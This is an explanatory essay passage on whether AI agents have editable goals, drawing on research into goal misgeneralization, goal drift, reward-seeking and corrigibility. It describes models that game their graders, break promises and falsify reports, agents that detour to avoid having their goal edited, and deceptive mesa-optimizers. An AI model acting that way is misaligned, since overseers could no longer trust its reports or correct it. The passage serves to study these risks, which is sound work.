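Experiments published in 2022 produced real cases of this problem, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts a well-known case in which an agent received a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. The reward was easy to read and depended on the coin, but it did not describe what the agent had learned to do.

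No measure based only on the training levels can distinguish "get the coin" from "go right" when both predict the same moves. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations. Arghal and colleagues add that an agent may have a goal but fail at the task because it lacks the ability. Examining the agent's internals could help in both cases, but the structural definition also has a gap, because an agent that has only learned a habit of running right may contain no objective to find.

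### Do coherent choices imply goals?

Another argument for expecting advanced AI to have goals, whatever its design, is that its choices will be coherent. Suppose an agent prefers cell 2 to cell 3, cell 1 to cell 2, and cell 3 to cell 1, and will pay a penny for each move to a cell it prefers. If it starts in cell 3, it will be back there after three moves and have lost three pence. According to coherence arguments, an agent that avoids such losses acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

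The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replies that acting in this way does not make an agent goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his reasoning as two claims, that any behaviour maximizes some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. Such a utility function can give the system one point whenever it does what its program makes it do, so even a robot that only twitches gets the maximum score. Every deterministic policy likewise looks perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness towards something else, such as the agent's final position.

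The comment accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but proposes a test that excludes the twitching robot. A system counts as goal-directed if its behaviour can be predicted from a description of its goal that is shorter than a description of its mechanism. A strong chess program qualifies easily, but a thermostat barely does, because "heat below 20 degrees" is about as short as "keep the room at 20 degrees".

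*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends a weaker version of the original claim. AI Impacts (2021), which published the reply, summarizes it as the view that coherence arguments may still count against behaviour they don't rule out. Training can create this kind of pressure. An agent that earns a discounted reward for reaching the door gets less if it walks in circles first, so training tends to remove the circling.

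This is a good reason to expect many trained agents to steer towards outcomes, but it depends on what people reward them for. Coherence alone doesn't give us this reason, so Shah's objection stands. Shah also expects most agents that maximize an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. A function that rewards a robot for each of its twitches is complex because it has to list every twitch.

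### What the world-model theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable agent contains a world model. Their theorem doesn't show that the agent has goals of its own, because the goals come from outside the agent. A vast table with an entry for every combination of history and goal would qualify as an agent under the theorem. Richens and colleagues note that the theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its world model to plan.

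The method can work even if the agent is not good at everything. The proof needs only n suitable either-or goals, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* shows that goals made from two different sub-goals are enough. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the recovered transition models had a low average error.

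Richens and colleagues recover an agent's transition model by giving it many goals in one environment. Finding a built-in goal requires a different experiment, because an observer generally has to see the best policy in several environments to determine a reward function fully from behaviour, as with the red and blue doors. A developer could therefore recover a good world model from an agent and still not know what the agent would pursue without instructions.

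### Retargeting a search

The practical case for explicit goals is that people could correct an agent by replacing its goal. John Wentworth proposed doing this to trained networks in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He argues that with very good tools for understanding networks, researchers could skip more complicated schemes and "just retarget the search" by finding the process that searches for plans and giving it a different goal.

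Correcting an agent by editing its goal requires that researchers can find the goal, that the goal drives the agent's actions, and that the edit changes only the agent's aim. STRIPS meets all three conditions because its goal formula directs the search and is separate from the operators. Trained networks may meet none of them.

The proposal assumes that training produces a general-purpose search that can work towards many goals. The evidence from networks is mixed. Editing the maze network's activations could move its target, but the rule for seeking cheese remained in its weights. Another network might generate ten plans from learned habits and pick the best. If all ten end at the door, ranking plans that stop at the key higher won't make the network stop there. Much of its aim would lie in the habits that generate the plans, and these could be spread across millions of weights.

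### Stated goals that do not drive behaviour

A language-model agent's goal is usually written in its prompt, where anyone can read it. The agent's behaviour can move away from that goal while the text stays the same, which researchers call goal drift. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested agents that had to switch goals after pursuing an instrumental goal, which is one that serves a further goal. Stating the main goal strongly was not enough to prevent drift in these tests, although it nearly eliminated drift in a different setting.

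The researchers then changed the first-phase history shown to the agents. One version was a single long message that repeated the same word fragment. The other kept the user's messages but replaced the agents' own replies with random repeated sentences. Drift was lower in the first version, which suggests that distance from the original instruction matters less than the agents' tendency to continue patterns.

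*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that newer agents resist direct pressure well. In a simulated stock market, they mostly kept to the goal of maximizing a hedge fund's profits. But when they continued from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too and did not return to the original goal. This could easily happen in practice if one model takes over another's unfinished work.

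An irrelevant object can also influence an agent that has a stated goal. Arghal and colleagues gave their grid-world agent two equally short routes to its goal, one of which passed a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without the key, although a difference this small could be due to chance.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating the original task during long runs, keeping a separate record of current goals and monitoring the agent for drift. The paper derives this advice from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in complex systems, not from experiments. The separate record is still useful, because a monitor can compare the agent's behaviour with the stated goal only if that goal is stored where the drift cannot affect it.

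### Pursuing what the grader rewards

An agent may also learn to pursue its reward instead of the task. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Such a model behaves as its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguishes reward-seeking from good intentions by changing what a model believes about its grader.

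The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred double quotation marks in code and users who preferred single ones. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. If R is the share of answers that mainly use double quotation marks, the measure is

R(grader prefers double, users prefer single) − R(grader prefers single, users prefer double).

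A positive result means that the model follows the grader. The documents must describe a conflict between the grader's preference and what users want, because if they described only the grader's preference, a helpful model might infer that users wanted the same thing.

To validate the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The measure usually identified the right party, but in three of four tests the user-pleasing model scored as slightly favouring the grader over users. They also tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding style, this version shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

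They then examined o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, at four stages of a reinforcement learning run before any safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model followed the grader more at later stages, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The model's choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

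The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool it needed to finish its task. New documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Training stage | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
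|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues concluded that the change was not adequately explained by the model absorbing the documents better at later stages, but they cannot exclude every bias in the documents. In the early stage, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general.

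If reward-seeking is the right explanation, the late model kept the same goal, and its behaviour changed enormously only because its belief about the grader changed. Judging a correction by its results is therefore risky. A developer who trains a reward-seeking model to stop lying may teach it only that graders punish lying in that kind of task. The model could then lie again where it expects no grader.

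The study measures behaviour, so it does not locate a goal that someone could edit. However, Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic result on Claude Fable 5, in which steering against an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. Some networks therefore represent the grader in a form that researchers can influence, although this is not a complete goal that they could replace.

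### Changing only the aim

Even when an edit changes the goal that drives an agent, other parts of the agent may still be designed for the old one. A* is a search method that first explores the states with the lowest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. Suppose the corridor agent is in cell 2 with the key, its goal is the door, and its estimate is the distance to cell 4. If someone changes the goal to "stand in cell 0" but leaves the estimate alone, the search examines cells 2, 3, 4, 1 and then 0, whereas with a correct estimate it would examine only cells 2, 1 and 0.

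In the corridor this wastes two steps of computation, but in a large problem the planner might run out of time. A chess engine has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Much of its strength comes from estimates of who is winning and tables of solved endgames. If its goal changed to keeping as many pawns as possible, those estimates and tables would be misleading or useless.

An edit that makes an agent less competent may be acceptable if the purpose is to stop it doing harm. An edit that leaves the agent competent but still partly pursuing its old goal is more worrying. For example, an agent with the new goal "reach the door without disturbing anyone" might still generate only the fastest routes. Developers would miss this if they tested only the edited goal, so they would also have to test the agent's plans in situations where the old and new goals lead to different actions.

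### Agents that resist correction

An agent that can represent its goal may also be able to predict that someone will change it. Suppose a technician is waiting in cell 1 to replace the goal "stand at the door" with "stay in cell 2". A planner whose transition model includes only cells and the key cannot account for this. If the model also predicts the edit, the planner finds that the agent will never reach the door after meeting the technician, so the route through cell 1 is worth 0 under the current goal. A detour that adds two steps to the six-step route is worth 0.9⁷, or 0.48. The planner chooses the detour, although nobody gave it a goal of protecting itself.

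To behave this way, an agent with an explicit goal must also predict the edit, evaluate the result by its present goal and have some way to avoid the technician. Designers can remove any of these conditions, for example by putting the editing controls out of the agent's reach. Uncertainty about what people want can also give the agent a reason to accept correction, as in the off-switch game. A network with only an implicit goal could still learn the same detour if training happened to reward it.

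Hubinger and colleagues describe a more deceptive possibility, in which a mesa-optimizer learns what its training rewards and pursues it only as a means to some other objective. Researchers who inspected the network would find an accurate representation of the intended goal, because the network needs one to perform well in training. They might wrongly conclude that the network shared this goal unless they established what it uses the representation for.

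*Inherited Goal Drift* warns that agents that resist drifting from their goals may also lack corrigibility, the tendency to accept correction. Wang and colleagues suggest separating a fast process that keeps the agent on its current goal from a slower one that reconsiders the goal after persistent failures, asking a human overseer if necessary. They argue that combining the two makes an agent either too rigid or prone to uncontrolled changes of goal.

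### Revising a goal towards the wrong standard

The slower process helps only if it moves the goal closer to what people want. Suppose the corridor's owner wants the agent at the door and has fitted a light that comes on when something is there. The agent gets a success signal whenever the light is on. It then steps into cell 1 and triggers a test switch that turns on the light. "Stand at the door" no longer accounts for every signal the agent has received, so it changes its goal hypothesis to "turn on the light".

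The new hypothesis about the goal passes a replay check, and the agent can achieve that goal in one step instead of six. Judging by its evidence, the agent has corrected a mistake, but the owner sees an agent that has stopped working. More evidence from the same light will only confirm the new goal.

The ARC-AGI-3 games avoid this problem because completing the level is both the objective and the signal the agent learns from. In most other work, tests, ratings and graders only approximate what people want, and an agent that keeps revising its goal to fit them will eventually learn their faults too. A reward-seeking model adapts to its grader in much the same way. The more accurately it learns what the grader rewards, the better it can exploit any difference between those rewards and what its developers intended.

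An explicit goal gives people a chance to apply a better standard, though it does not supply one. The owner could require approval for changes to the goal, see that the agent proposed to replace "stand at the door" with "turn on the light", and reject the change before the agent acted on it. If the agent were a trained network without a readable goal, the owner would first have to notice that it had begun stopping in cell 1 and then work out why.
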